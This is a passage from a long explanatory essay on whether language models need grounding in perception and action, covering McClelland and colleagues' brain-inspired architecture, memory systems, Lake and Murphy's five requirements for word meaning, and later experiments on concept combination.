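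Transformers are networks built around attention. GPT-3 and most chatbots since have used attention in one direction only, from each word back to the words before it. When such a model reaches "beard", it can no longer change its embedding of "man". Hill (2024) didn't think this mattered much. In *Why transformers are obviously good models of language*, Hill suggested that the early layers of a deep network can work out several readings of a sentence in parallel, and that later layers can compare them with the input and keep the one that fits. Hill called this an exercise in constraint satisfaction. The practical success of one-directional models supports Hill's view.

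Attention can also connect words that are far apart. In another of the 2020 examples, John puts beer in a cooler and goes off to play volleyball, and someone takes the beer out. When John opens the cooler, the beer is "gone". If someone took the ice instead, the beer is "warm". Attention can connect "took the ice" directly to the missing word however much text comes between them, as long as both are within the model's context window, the span of text it can process at once.

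### The brain as a blueprint

McClelland and colleagues turned to the brain to work out what was missing. They describe several areas of the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, connected in both directions so that each can influence the others. Some areas handle sights and speech sounds, and three more combine information from different sources.

One of the three, near the front of the temporal lobe, represents objects. It combines how a thing looks, sounds and feels with what it's called, and damage there impairs both naming things and using them properly. A second network, mainly in the parietal lobes, represents the wider context, such as a scene in which a detective searches a flat. Its activity is largely the same whether a person watches a film, hears someone tell the story or remembers it later, and it changes most at the boundaries between scenes. The third is the language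 system. Damage to some language areas leaves concrete nouns largely intact but severely impairs words like "if" and "by", so McClelland and colleagues tentatively suggest that these areas may also help represent how the objects in a situation are related.

A newer account supports the general picture but not that suggestion. In *What does it mean to understand language?*, Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2025) argue that the brain's core language system produces only a "shallow" meaning, based on how people use words, and that deeper understanding requires sending this information to other areas, which build models of minds, objects and places. One piece of evidence is that the language areas respond as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sentence about walking a dog in the park. If those areas represented relations in real situations, they would probably respond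 differently to nonsense.

The two accounts also differ about timing. In the 2020 account, all parts of the system constrain one another from the start. Casto and colleagues think that the language system always makes a first pass and that export follows only sometimes, perhaps not at all when someone is half-listening. They present this as a hypothesis to test and concede that earlier evidence on embodied language is unsettled. But they compare the core language system to early text-only models such as GPT-2. If they are right, a text-only model resembles one part of the system a person uses to understand, which is roughly what McClelland and colleagues had said.

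### Two speeds of learning

None of these cortical areas can store a new experience after a single exposure. McClelland had worked on this problem since the 1990s, in a theory called complementary learning systems. The neocortex learns through small changes to its connections over many experiences. It has to learn slowly because a large change to store one new fact would interfere with what the same connections already store. So the brain has a second system in the medial temporal lobes, which include the hippocampus. This system quickly stores a single experience by linking its parts, such as what you saw, what someone said and where you were.

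In McClelland and colleagues' example, you see a numbat, a small Australian marsupial, for the first time while someone tells you its name and that it eats termites. The fast system stores the sight, the words and the setting together. Over time, the neocortex can also absorb the new knowledge if the numbat keeps coming up in between more familiar things.

People with damage to the fast system keep their general knowledge and can still follow a conversation, but they have great trouble learning new words. McClelland and colleagues saw the same pattern in GPT-3. It could use an invented word sensibly a sentence after reading it, but it did not retain the word once its context window was cleared.

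### The proposed machine

McClelland and colleagues sketched a machine with a counterpart to each part of their account of the brain. It receives a sequence of pictures paired with written descriptions. These pairs form episodes, and the episodes form stories.

Two subsystems handle each pair, one for the objects in the picture and one for the words. During training, the designer hides or distorts some of the words and objects, and the subsystems learn to restore them. They use the kind of attention described above, but the queries run across both subsystems, so the picture can help restore a hidden word and the words can help restore a hidden object. For example, if "bat" were hidden in the description and the picture showed a baseball field, the picture would help restore the word.

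A third subsystem keeps track of context. It makes a compressed summary after each pair and can query its summaries of earlier pairs in the same episode. It exchanges information with the other two subsystems, so a description can use what happened a few pictures ago.

The last part is an external memory for everything outside the current episode. After each picture-text pair, a network compresses the pair and the state of all three subsystems into a single list of numbers and stores it in a slot. Later, any part of a new experience can serve as a query. If a numbat appears in a picture without a caption, its image retrieves the stored list, which includes information about its name and the termites. McClelland and colleagues thought the system might also need something like the brain's frontal lobes to direct the other parts, but left that for later.

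This was a sketch, with no results. Its authors said that it left important issues open, and that building it was a long-term project.

### Sound, touch, action and metaphor

McClelland and colleagues thought that a full model would need sound, touch, a sense of force and information about its own actions, in addition to pictures and captions. Each source gives the learner more to predict, and something obvious in one source can help it learn about another. They hoped that these additional sources would reduce the amount of text that models need. Xie and Alanwar (2026) write in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* that by the age of 20 a person has taken in between 30 and 400 million words, which is between a thousandth and a hundred-thousandth of what a large language model trains on.

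McClelland and colleagues gave action a special role because a learner that sees what its own actions do has a basis for the ideas of cause and effect, and for the idea that objects still exist when out of sight. Such a learner may also find new combinations of familiar words easier to understand, because the world itself is made of parts that can be recombined. When John picks an apple and gives it to Mary, for example, only a few things are involved and almost everything else stays the same. As an early step, they pointed to an agent that had learned to follow instructions in a simulated room.

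Abstract words such as "justice" and "career" are harder because they don't name physical objects. McClelland and colleagues suggest that people understand many abstract meanings through metaphors based on concrete ones. A career is a path, and grasping an idea is somewhat like grasping a cup. According to theories they cite, the brain reuses some of the circuits for grabbing objects when we understand what it means to grasp an idea. They don't rely only on metaphor, noting that plain word embeddings already place "justice" closer to "law" than to "peanut". They also note that some properties, such as who owns a thing, exist only in a social setting, and that we learn about them mainly through language. Their account therefore relies on text for much of the meaning of abstract words, though it's hard to tell from the paper how much.

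### What developers built

Developers have adopted the pairing of pictures with text more fully than any other part of the sketch. A typical model that accepts images converts each one into a series of embeddings and applies attention to these and the words together, so a patch of a photograph can change the embedding of "bat" just as the word "hit" can. But the training is usually less balanced than in the proposal. Many of these models learn mainly to predict text with the help of the picture, and much less to restore missing objects from words.

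Developers largely avoided the need for a context subsystem by making the context window longer instead of summarising earlier parts of an episode. BERT's window covered a couple of sentences. McClelland gives figures of about 4,000 tokens for the GPT-3 series and 32,000 for GPT-4 in his undated slides, *Capturing Intelligence in Brains and Machines*. Some current models can take in several books at once, so the example of John's beer is no longer a problem.

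Videos are still long enough to require something like the original idea of a context network that changes at the edges of scenes. *EMMA* (2026) describes a system that divides a video into events wherever both the picture and the speech suggest a boundary. It stores the events at three levels of detail and searches from the broadest level down. This system is a fair approximation of the original network.

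The sketch also had an object subsystem with equal standing to the language subsystem, but most developers have made language central instead. According to Xie and Alanwar, most multimodal systems convert images, sounds and even a robot's movements into tokens, and a language model then processes all of them.

### Where language should sit

Xie and Alanwar think language belongs at a model's boundary, where the model communicates with people, rather than in the middle, and that the model's internal representations needn't be linguistic. They compare language to a codebook that a community shares. The word "car" is an index into the book, and it points to something the listener has learned through the senses. A text-only model can learn how the entries relate to one another, but can only infer what a sighted person perceives. They also note that people with severe loss of language can still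 do arithmetic and reason about other minds, and that networks trained on images alone now match those trained on images with captions.

Their experiments test whether words and pictures constrain each other in current models as they would in an ideal observer. In one, six vision-language models had to estimate a marker's position on a ruled line from a picture, blurred to varying degrees, and a sentence giving a wider or narrower range for the position. The picture and the sentence disagreed slightly. An ideal observer would rely more on whichever was more reliable. All six models shifted toward the more reliable clue, but by 11% to 82% of the ideal amount. Between 39% and 78% of their answers copied the midpoint of the range in the sentence.

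The models answered according to the picture more often in a test with recoloured photographs. When shown an object in the wrong colour, such as a purple banana, they reported the colour in the picture 64% to 79% of the time. Naming the object in the question ("banana" instead of "object") lowered the chance of a correct answer by 4 to 9 percentage points.

Xie and Alanwar found the opposite problem in a simulated robot. They placed it in a familiar scene and gave it the instruction for a different task that was also possible there. In a set of tasks that all shared one scene, so that only the instruction distinguished them, the robot's control program carried out the new instruction 97% of the time. In another set, where each task had its own arrangement of objects, it almost never did, because it had learned to recognise the task from the arrangement rather than from the words. A second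 program, trained differently, followed the new instruction in 28% of such cases and completed neither task in 42%.

Training a network on words and pictures together doesn't ensure that it will use both. If one is enough to get the right answer during training, the network may never learn to use the other. The 2020 sketch partly guards against this, because the network needs the picture to restore a hidden word when the other words don't determine it. But this depends on the data, and the words in many captions can be predicted without the picture. Xie and Alanwar recommend training data in which each source carries information that the others lack.

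Their larger recommendation has less support. The models in the marker test had at most 32 billion parameters, four of the six were built on the same family of language model, and the robots were simulated. More importantly, the researchers never compared similar systems with language in the middle and at the boundary. They found a real fault in current systems, but moving language to the boundary might not fix it. They acknowledge that the move would also have a drawback, since people can read at least some of a model's reasoning when it reasons in words.

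### Does the memory objection still hold?

In 2018, McClelland had divided the problem of new words into inference and integration. Inference is working out what a new word probably means. If you read that John saw "a cute little wompamuck" behind a tree, you infer that a wompamuck is probably a small furry animal, partly because the word resembles "chipmunk". Integration is keeping what you inferred so that you can use it later. GPT-3 was already quite good at inference. The objection was about integration, and in 2024 Hill still thought it applied to chatbots, because one you argue heatedly with on a Friday is unlikely to treat you differently on Monday.

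Many assistants can now remember the quarrel. They save notes from past conversations and search them when a new one begins, which is a version of the external memory in the sketch. What a model learns in a conversation no longer has to be lost when its context window is cleared.

The numbat is a harder case, because these memories often hold only text. *TeleMem* (2026) reports that Mem0, one such memory system, accepts images but reduces them to captions. *MemVerse* (2025) also turns images, video and sound into text before storing them. If the stored caption is "small striped animal, called a numbat, eats termites", the system will retrieve it for another numbat only if it describes that animal in similar words. Retrieval would be more reliable if the bundle included the animal's appearance.

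In *Grounded Language Learning Fast and Slow* (2020), Hill, Tieleman and four other DeepMind researchers gave a simulated agent a memory of this kind. The agent looked at three unfamiliar objects and heard a nonsense name for each, such as "dax". It stored the words as keys and the sights as values, so a later request for the dax retrieved what a dax looked like. It chose the right object 98% of the time, against 33% for guessing. A transformer with no separate memory did equally well when its window covered the whole episode. When the window was much shorter, the transformer fell to 73%, while the agent with the memory stayed at 98%. Neither did better than guessing unless it was also trained to reconstruct what it had seen and heard, which fits the 2020 sketch's emphasis on filling gaps.

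Some newer systems keep more than captions. M3-Agent follows people and objects through long videos by sight and sound, but it is still unreliable. *Advancing Multimodal Agent Reasoning with Long-Term Neuro-Symbolic Memory* (2026) reports that it correctly answered 30.7% of questions about videos filmed from a robot's point of view and 48.9% of questions about videos from the web. On *M³Exam* (2026), a test of memory for long histories of conversation, images and documents, leading models could recall things from a single session but had trouble connecting words with images and combining information from several sessions.

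Integration in McClelland's full sense also requires the slow system to change, which it doesn't do in most products. Suri and Manocha (2026), in *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs*, write that current memory systems have "a sophisticated hippocampus and no neocortex", because the model looks things up but its weights stay fixed. In their system, a second network reads past conversations and produces a small set of changes to the model's weights, while an ordinary text memory supplies exact details such as dates.

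On one test of memory for long conversations, a model with 4 billion parameters answered 40.6% of questions correctly with the text memory alone, 22.0% with the weight changes alone and 51.6% with both. The weight changes helped most when the text memory failed to find the relevant passage. These results are encouraging for the idea of two complementary systems, although the models are small and the conversations are text-only. On a second test, the same model did somewhat better with Mem0, but the difference could be due to chance. The weight changes are also added on top of underlying weights that stay frozen, so the system is still some way from having the equivalent of a neocortex that keeps learning.

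One could object that language models already have both systems. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) compares the context window to the hippocampus, because it takes in new details immediately, and further training to the replay of memories during sleep. The comparison fits what the two mechanisms can do better than what usually happens, because developers decide when to train a model and on what, and most conversations never affect its weights.

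McClelland has since come to think that the fast system does more than the 2020 paper claimed, because of the "reversal curse" that other researchers reported in 2023. A model trained on new facts of the form "A is B" usually can't answer when the question starts from B. McClelland quotes figures in which models answered correctly 50.0% and 96.7% of the time in the direction they had learned, and 0.0% and 0.1% in reverse. When the fact is in the context window, models reverse it easily. McClelland's explanation is that people don't seem to learn new facts directly in their neocortical connections either, and rely on the medial temporal lobes.

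In *Latent learning* (2025), Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, including McClelland, tested this idea on small networks trained from scratch. The networks learned thousands of facts in one direction and could reverse facts placed in front of them, but they scored close to zero on reversing facts they knew only from training. When the researchers retrieved the original training example and put it back in the context window, the networks did very well. In the earlier theory, the fast system mainly protected old knowledge from new. In this account, it also lets a learner return to an old experience and learn something from it that it had no reason to learn at the time. For example, someone who heard in passing that numbats eat termites could use that memory years later, when asked to name an animal that eats termites.

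The researchers made sure that each retrieval included something relevant, so the experiment did not test the hardest part of using a real memory, which is finding the right experience among thousands. Retrieval also helped much less when the training examples gave the network no practice in using information from its context. The network then reversed only about 12% of the test facts, even with the right example in its context.

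## Lake and Murphy: five things a theory of word meaning must explain

Lake and Murphy started from what people do with words, whereas McClelland and colleagues started from the brain and sketched a machine to match it. Brenden Lake, who builds computer models of how people learn, and Gregory Murphy, a psychologist who studies concepts, asked whether a language model could serve as a theory of how people understand words. Engineers rarely claimed that their programs were such theories, but some psychologists did, because the programs' similarity scores for pairs of words often matched people's.

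Lake and Murphy side with those who argue for grounding, but they also examined models that had learned from pictures and from acting in simulated rooms, and thought these fell short too. In their view, the models lacked knowledge of how the world works.

### Words as pointers to concepts

Lake and Murphy adopt the usual view in psychology that a word points to a concept, which is part of what a person knows about the world. The meaning of "dog" can't simply be the set of all dogs, because today's set probably has no members in common with the set of thirty years ago, yet the word still means the same thing. Nor could anyone keep all those dogs in mind. The concept of a dog covers how dogs look and sound, what they eat and what they are likely to do. Perception and movement connect it to actual dogs. Seeing a dog activates the concept, which may lead you to say "There's the dog" or to stroke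 it.

In one of their examples, Marjorie tells Todd that she can't come to a reception because of Fred, and explains that Fred is her dog. Todd understands at once because the word "dog" gives him access to what he knows about feeding, walks and how dogs behave when left alone, none of which she mentioned. Words can also change concepts. A child who calls a goat a cow and hears that it's a goat may start to notice its beard and longer head.

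This view explains why similarity scores didn't impress Lake and Murphy much, though they agreed that the scores had improved. An embedding method from the 1990s placed "dog" near "barked", "leash" and "kennel", while a newer one placed it near "puppy", "canine" and "cat". BERT also moved "bank" towards "shore" in a sentence about swimming. But you can know how similar things are without knowing what they are. In a 1973 study, people's similarity ratings arranged mammals mainly by size and by how predatory they were. Knowing that an animal is medium-sized and moderately predatory isn't enough to recognise it at the zoo. Modern embeddings hold far more information than two numbers, but Lake and Murphy doubted that it was the information people need to use a word.

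### The five requirements

They listed five things that people do with words and that a theory of word meaning has to explain:

| What people do | Example |
|---|---|
| Describe a scene in front of them, or understand a description of it | "The orangutan is using a makeshift umbrella." |
| Choose words to suit their own desires, goals or plans | "I am looking for a knife to cut the butter." |
| Respond appropriately to instructions and requests | "Pick up the knife carefully." |
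| Produce and understand new combinations of concepts | "That's a real apartment dog." |
| Change their beliefs because of what someone says | "Sharks are fish but dolphins are mammals." |

A model can qualify without a camera or hands if its word meanings contain the information it would need to do these things once someone attached the equipment. Without this allowance, a text-only model would fail at describing a scene or picking up a knife merely because it lacks the equipment.

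On choosing words to suit a goal, Lake and Murphy compared two kinds of dialogue program but ran no experiment. A flight-booking program had a goal, and its words led to real tickets, but it mostly produced ready-made sentences and had no information about what an aeroplane looks like. Chatbots wrote more freely but only responded to what the user had said. On following instructions, Lake and Murphy relied mainly on experiments in which simulated agents often failed when familiar words came in new combinations. They also gave GPT-2 the instruction "Pick up the knife", and it continued, "If the blade is still on, place it in your pocket."

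### Umbrellas made of leaves

Lake and Murphy tested scene description with a network that writes captions for photographs. Its training set included about 1,600 scenes with suitcases and 2,750 with umbrellas, each with five captions written by people. The network did well on new photographs of the same kind, and correctly captioned one of some cats lying in a suitcase. But it described a blue car with its bonnet open as having a suitcase on top, and a dresser with open drawers as having a suitcase on it.

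For umbrellas, Lake and Murphy chose photographs of animals sheltering from the rain under leaves or flowers. They gave these to an image recogniser, a network that scores a picture against 1,000 labels. It had identified ordinary umbrellas perfectly, but for the animal photographs its median rank for "umbrella" was 181st and its best was 42nd. The labels it ranked higher included "volcano", "stove" and "grey whale". The captioning network used the word "umbrella" for only one of the photographs. Lake and Murphy admit that a person might not think of the word unprompted either, but a person would see why it fits.

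The umbrella test is weak evidence about language models, because the recogniser had learned to sort photographs under labels and had never processed a sentence about keeping dry. But the test does illustrate a good objection to simple grounding. A photograph shows the shape of an umbrella but doesn't directly show what an umbrella is for. Someone who hears "I got the knife, but the handle was broken" needs to know what the handle does, and that the knife will now be harder to use but still dangerous. A network can match thousands of knives to their captions without learning any of this. Children seem to learn what an object is for along with its name. After learning what a new gadget is called, they won't use the name for a similar one that lacks the part that makes it work.

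Adding pictures therefore didn't give these models knowledge of parts, functions and goals. Lake and Murphy thought video or realistic simulations might help, but expected that models would also need explicitly structured representations of objects and their relations. They also mentioned the possibility of joining a vision system to a model trained on a large body of text, which may well contain sentences about broken handles and dull blades. Text could then supply much of what the pictures leave out, since people often write about what things are for.

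### Empty stores and dirty bowls

Empty stores typically lose money, although neither stores nor empty things in general do. You can work this out because you know that stores make money by selling things and that an empty store has no customers. In 1988, Murphy asked some people how typical a property was of a combination ("empty stores") and others how typical it was of the noun or the adjective alone. For 15 of 18 combinations, the property was what psychologists call emergent, meaning that people rated it as more typical of the combination than of either part.

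GPT-2 didn't answer questions reliably, so Lake and Murphy compared the probabilities it assigned to text. They measured the probability of the ending "lose money." after five openings: "Empty stores", "Crowded stores", "Stores", "Regular stores" and "Empty things". GPT-2's results matched people's judgments if the ending was most probable after "Empty stores".

GPT-2 agreed on 7 of the 15 combinations, where guessing would give about 3. "Empty stores" was one of the failures, because GPT-2 rated regular stores as more likely to lose money. It also rated rust as more likely on new saws than on ancient ones, and stickiness as more likely in clean bowls than in dirty ones. Two of the successes may have come from repeated words, as in "Green bicycles are painted green". Adding a sentence of context before each item left the score at 7.

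This method may underestimate what GPT-2 learned about bowls, because the probability of an ending depends on what people write as well as on what is true, and few people write that dirty bowls are sticky. On the other hand, Lake and Murphy thought their test might have been too easy, since the model's large body of training text probably included many of the combinations.

### Squirrels are mammals, but a squirrel is a bird

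A model must have beliefs before it can change them, so Lake and Murphy tested BERT for beliefs about animals. Its answers changed with the wording. In "Sharks are fish but dolphins are ...", BERT favoured "mammals" over "birds" or "fish", but when "and" replaced "but", it favoured "birds". It also favoured "mammals" for "Dolphins are ..." but "fish" for "A dolphin is a ...".

They then tried 31 animals in the singular and the plural, with bird, insect, mammal and fish as the possible answers. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

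| | Correct, singular | Correct, plural | Different answers to the two forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 54.8% | 77.4% | 51.6% |
| GPT-2 | 83.9% | 77.4% | 35.5% |

BERT classed "squirrels" as mammals but "a squirrel" as a bird. Both models did worse on body parts. Given 19 animals and a choice of legs, fins or wings, BERT chose wings for every animal when it was named in the singular, and was wrong every time.

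The inconsistency is more revealing than the errors. A person can wrongly believe that whales are fish, but hardly anyone believes it of one whale and not of whales in general. Lake and Murphy concluded that the models' answers depended too closely on wording to count as beliefs. Their evidence is less decisive than the percentages make it seem, because they were comparing words to which BERT gave low probabilities. After "Dolphins are", for example, it gave "mammals" a probability of 0.24% and "fish" 0.14%.

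Their remaining complaint was that models are hard to correct. GPT-2 once wrote a story in which some unicorns had a "distinctive horn" and, in the next sentence, four horns. You can correct a person by telling them that unicorns have exactly one horn, but adding that sentence to GPT-2's training text would barely change its weights.

### Why the argument doesn't depend on embodied concepts

Psychologists had criticised text-based models before, often by appealing to theories of embodied concepts. Lawrence Barsalou, for example, argued that a concept is a kind of re-enactment of perception and movement. On that theory, thinking about a knife involves partly simulating what it is like to see or grip one, so a system that had never seen or gripped anything would have nothing to simulate.

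Lake and Murphy take no side on whether this theory is right. Even if human concepts are abstract and contain nothing like an image or a movement, a person still needs some way to connect the word "car" to the concept, and the concept to the actual car coming down the road. Text-based models lacked that connection whichever theory is right. Giving a model a body wouldn't satisfy Lake and Murphy either if it learned only to match patterns of sight and movement to words, because it still wouldn't know why Marjorie has to go home to Fred.

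They also thought the debate about embodiment had relied on the wrong experiments. Researchers typically added perceptual information to a text-based model and checked whether it then predicted people's ratings of word pairs better. Such a test only measures how the model relates words to other words, so it can't show whether the model could describe a scene.

This argument is about human-like meaning, one of the three senses of "needed". Lake and Murphy are therefore less committed than Bisk and colleagues were to the claim that models need bodies, but they set stricter requirements for what a model must learn from whatever experience it gets.

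### Chocolate crocodiles

These tests used models from 2019 or earlier. Later models did much better at combining concepts, even before most of them accepted images as input. Coil and Shwartz (2023), in *From chocolate bunny to chocolate crocodile*, asked GPT-3 to explain noun compounds, which are phrases such as "chocolate bunny". Human judges accepted 95.6% of its explanations for existing compounds. For 105 compounds that were rare on the web or absent from it, such as "chocolate crocodile", they accepted 83.8% of GPT-3's explanations and 73.3% of those written by other people.

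The human score is probably too low. The writers were online workers earning 12 cents per answer, and working out a new concept takes time. The judges also rejected some reasonable explanations. Still, GPT-3 was clearly good at this task, and the question is how it did so well.

GPT-3 may have copied its explanations. Coil and Shwartz searched a large collection of web text for sequences of three to five words from those explanations, and often found them. They concluded that copying explained much of GPT-3's success. Their figures support this better for existing compounds than for new ones. With new compounds, the right answers mostly used sequences that didn't appear in the web text, and the wrong answers overlapped with it more. One wrong answer described a chocolate crocodile as a large, aggressive African reptile, which reads like a remembered definition of "crocodile".

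Another possibility is that GPT-3 relied on patterns it had learned for individual words. People interpret new compounds systematically. They tend to read "stew skillet" as a skillet for cooking stew, because a skillet is an artifact and artifacts have uses, but "swamp squash" as a squash that grows in swamps. In *Systematicity in GPT-3's Interpretation of Novel English Noun Compounds*, Li, Carlson and Potts (2022) found that GPT-3's readings closely matched people's. To test whether it was reasoning about artifacts and natural kinds in general, they made up words, told GPT-3 which kind of thing each one named, and used them in compounds. According to Coil and Shwartz, this work found no evidence that GPT-3 followed the human principles, and showed GPT-3 defining a "banana table" as a banana.

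Models could also fail to detect nonsensical combinations. *The Two Word Test* (2023) used 1,768 pairs of nouns that 150 people had rated for meaningfulness, from "baby boy" to "goat sky". GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard consistently classified highly nonsensical pairs as sensible. Asking models only to explain meaningful compounds can't reveal this fault.

The closest successor to Murphy's test is a set of 12,315 examples by Song, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Is a Peeled Apple Still Red?*, which distinguishes the properties that a combination inherits, gains or loses. An apple on a toothpick is still red but is now unstable, and a rotten apple is no longer crisp. Most of the phrases are unusual. Their words typically occur together about half as often as expected by chance, while the words of ordinary two-word concepts occur together roughly 55 times more often than chance.

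Song and colleagues gave models a noun and an emergent property and asked for a phrase describing something with that property. For "apple" and "rare", a good answer is "a blue apple", since neither apples nor blue things are rare. Models from 2024, including OpenAI's reasoning model o1, struggled. They often chose a word that already had the property by itself, so they didn't need to combine anything. They improved when the researchers made them explore related concepts step by step first, so they may have struggled partly with searching for an answer rather than with what they had learned. Inventing such phrases is also harder than anything Lake and Murphy asked of GPT-2.

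### What makes something a mop

Lake and Murphy thought models lacked knowledge of what things are for and how they work. *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in GPT-3 and -4* (Musker and Pavlick, 2023) tested this with stories that psychologists, including Barsalou, had written for people in 2004.

In one story, Jane wants to wipe up some water and makes an object from thick cloth and a four-foot stick. Later John, who also has water to wipe up, finds the object and presses the cloth against the spill. Each of four other versions changes one detail:

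- **History:** the cloth gets stuck to the stick by accident while Jane is clearing the attic.
- **Structure:** the object has plastic bags in place of the cloth.
- **Goal:** John is looking for food and picks up the object without thinking.
- **Action:** John presses the bare end of the stick against the water.

After each version, people answered whether John probably wiped up the water, whether the story illustrated the function of a mop, and whether it was appropriate to call the object a mop. The theory behind the stories predicts that structure will matter more than history, and action more than goal. If you already know that the object is absorbent and that John is pressing the right end against the water, why someone made it makes little difference. People's answers to the first two questions fit the prediction well. When they judged whether the object could be called a mop, structure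 mattered most. Similarly, flattening a bowl does more to stop it being a bowl than using it as a spoon does.

GPT-3 answered 13 of 15 simple questions about mops, pencils and whistles correctly, including whether a mop made of unabsorbent material would work. But in the stories it followed the predicted order in only 4 of 6 comparisons, even with the format in which it performed best. It also gave nearly the same answers to all three questions, as if whether something works and whether it is a mop were one question. GPT-4's answers had a rank correlation of 0.88 with people's when it answered yes or no, and 0.92 when it used the same seven-point scale as they did (1 would be a perfect match). Structure also had the most influence on its answers about naming.

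The study covers only three objects, and some of its stories have flaws. In one, a man whispers a dog's name into a broken shell instead of blowing it like a whistle. The intended answer is that the dog won't come, but GPT-3 reasonably predicted that it would. Even so, GPT-4's result is hard to explain if models only learn which words go together, because the stories never call the object a mop and the answers depend on what touches the water and how.

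### Do a model's concepts hang together?

The squirrel example with BERT raised the question of whether a model has one concept of a squirrel or a different one for each way of asking, and a single test can't settle that. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, gave people and GPT-3 three tasks involving 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians: listing and checking the features of each thing, choosing which of two things is more like a third, and rating pairs for similarity from 1 to 7.

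They calculated how far apart the 30 concepts were in each task, then measured how much of the variation in one task's distances could be explained by another's. If the same concepts underlie all three tasks, that share should be high.

| Tasks compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Features and choices | 96% | 72% |
| Features and ratings | 84% | under 50% |
| Choices and ratings | 72% | under 50% |

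The human features came from Dutch speakers in Belgium and the other human data from English speakers in the United States, which makes their agreement more impressive. GPT-3's features matched the Belgians' well, at 89%, so a researcher who used only that task would have thought its concepts were very humanlike. The main problem was its ratings. Suresh and colleagues suggest that a model like GPT-3 has no stable core of concepts, because it computes each word's representation anew from the surrounding text.

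The comparison slightly favours people, because the human ratings were averages over ten people, which removes a lot of noise. Nobody measured whether any one person was consistent across the three tasks. GPT-3 may also simply have been bad at using rating scales, as Musker and Pavlick found when they gave it one.

More recent work looks inside the models instead of relying on their answers. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, used models trained only to predict the next word in text. The models were given descriptions paired with words, then had to supply the word for a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite". Meta's LLaMA3-70B gave exactly the right word 79.5% of the time after one example and 89.5% after 24.

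The researchers recorded the model's internal representation of each described thing and measured how close together these representations were. This arrangement stayed nearly the same whichever examples came first. The arrangement after 24 examples had a 0.97 correlation with the one after 120. Models that did well on the task had similar arrangements, and those whose arrangements were closest to LLaMA3-70B's did better on other tests of language and reasoning.

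So text-only training can produce a stable set of relations among concepts, which BERT seemed to lack. Xu and colleagues take this as support for the view that meaning is conceptual role. Their result doesn't contradict the 2023 result from Suresh and colleagues, who changed the task, because Xu and colleagues kept the task the same and changed only the examples. Xu and colleagues also warn that a model may not use these relations when it writes ordinary text. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) argues, based on a similar text-trained model, that such structured representations do support the model's inferences.

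### Which requirements models now meet

Combining concepts is the requirement language models have come closest to meeting through text. GPT-3 could explain most new compounds, though newer models still had trouble inventing them.

Current models partly meet the requirement of changing beliefs. A model can save a note of a correction, but its weights stay fixed, so the note is closer to a reminder than to the permanent change Lake and Murphy had in mind.

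Multimodal models now routinely describe photographs, and agents carry out long instructions on a computer. However, the marker and robot experiments by Xie and Alanwar show that such systems can still neglect either the picture or the words. Developers built these systems mostly without the explicitly structured representations that Lake and Murphy had expected models to need.

Whether models choose words to suit their own goals is the hardest of the five to judge. An agent booking a flight asks for your travel dates because it needs them, which the chatbots of 2020 could not do. But you gave the agent that goal, and Lake and Murphy were writing about people's own desires and plans. None of these experiments tests whether a model has desires or plans of its own.

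A model that meets a requirement may also do so differently from people. Musker and Pavlick make this point about their own result. Psychologists generally assumed that only someone with concepts grounded in the physical world and in people's goals would answer the mop questions as people do. GPT-4 had learned from text, or at most from text and images, but it answered them that way too. This suggests that the test doesn't detect grounding, so it can't show that GPT-4 has human concepts, and people's answers are no longer evidence that their own concepts are grounded.

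Lake and Murphy suggested a better test, which is whether a model makes the same mistakes as people and finds the same things hard. The evidence from this test is mixed. GPT-4 gave structure the same special weight in naming as people did. But *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?* (2024) reports that models can handle new pairs of adjectives and nouns without reproducing the full range of people's answers. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, people picked the odd one out of three things, and the model's internal arrangement predicted their choice 52.4% of the time. Guessing would be right 33% of the time, and the highest possible score was about 68% because people disagreed with one another. The model did worst when people had judged by colour or texture.

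## Can text alone fix what words refer to?

None of the experiments so far could refute the claim that grounding is needed in principle, so the arguments for it matter more. Harnad's dictionary was one such argument. Bender and Koller (2020) made the case against language models in *Climbing towards NLU*, and much of the later philosophical work on these models is a reply to that paper.

### The octopus and the cable

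The computational linguists Bender and Koller define form as whatever people can observe of language, such as marks on a page or the movements of a speaker's mouth. They define meaning as a relation between a form and a communicative intent, which is what the speaker wants to get across or get done. The intent behind "Open the window!", for example, concerns a real window. They also recognise a standing meaning, which stays constant from one use to the next. If a photographer asks you to "do a Napoleon", you start from the standing meaning of the name and work out that you should put a hand inside your coat. Standing meaning must also connect with the world, because it has to let people check whether a sentence is true.

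Their argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form and something outside language.
2. A model trained only to predict text gets nothing but form.
3. Form alone doesn't carry enough signal for a learner to work out what it is related to.
4. So such a model can't learn meaning, however much text it gets.

Their conclusion applies only to models trained solely to predict text. They accept that a model might learn some meaning from captioned photographs, or even from text in which someone has marked which sentences logically follow from others.

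A thought experiment about an octopus is meant to illustrate the argument. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is extremely good at finding patterns, and it learns to predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

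Small talk goes well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B the instructions and asks for suggestions. The octopus has no idea what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it falls back on "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to say in reply to similar messages. A may be satisfied with this, but only because A supplies the meaning. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who has grabbed some sticks and begs for help in making a weapon. The octopus has nothing useful to say. (When Bender and Koller described the same emergency to GPT-2, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!")

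The argument assumes that form carries too little information for a learner to work out what words refer to. But learners can find out about things they don't observe from the effects of those things. Physicists, for example, can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produces them. People's intentions and the things they write about likewise shape text, so the argument needs some special reason why a learner couldn't infer these from text.

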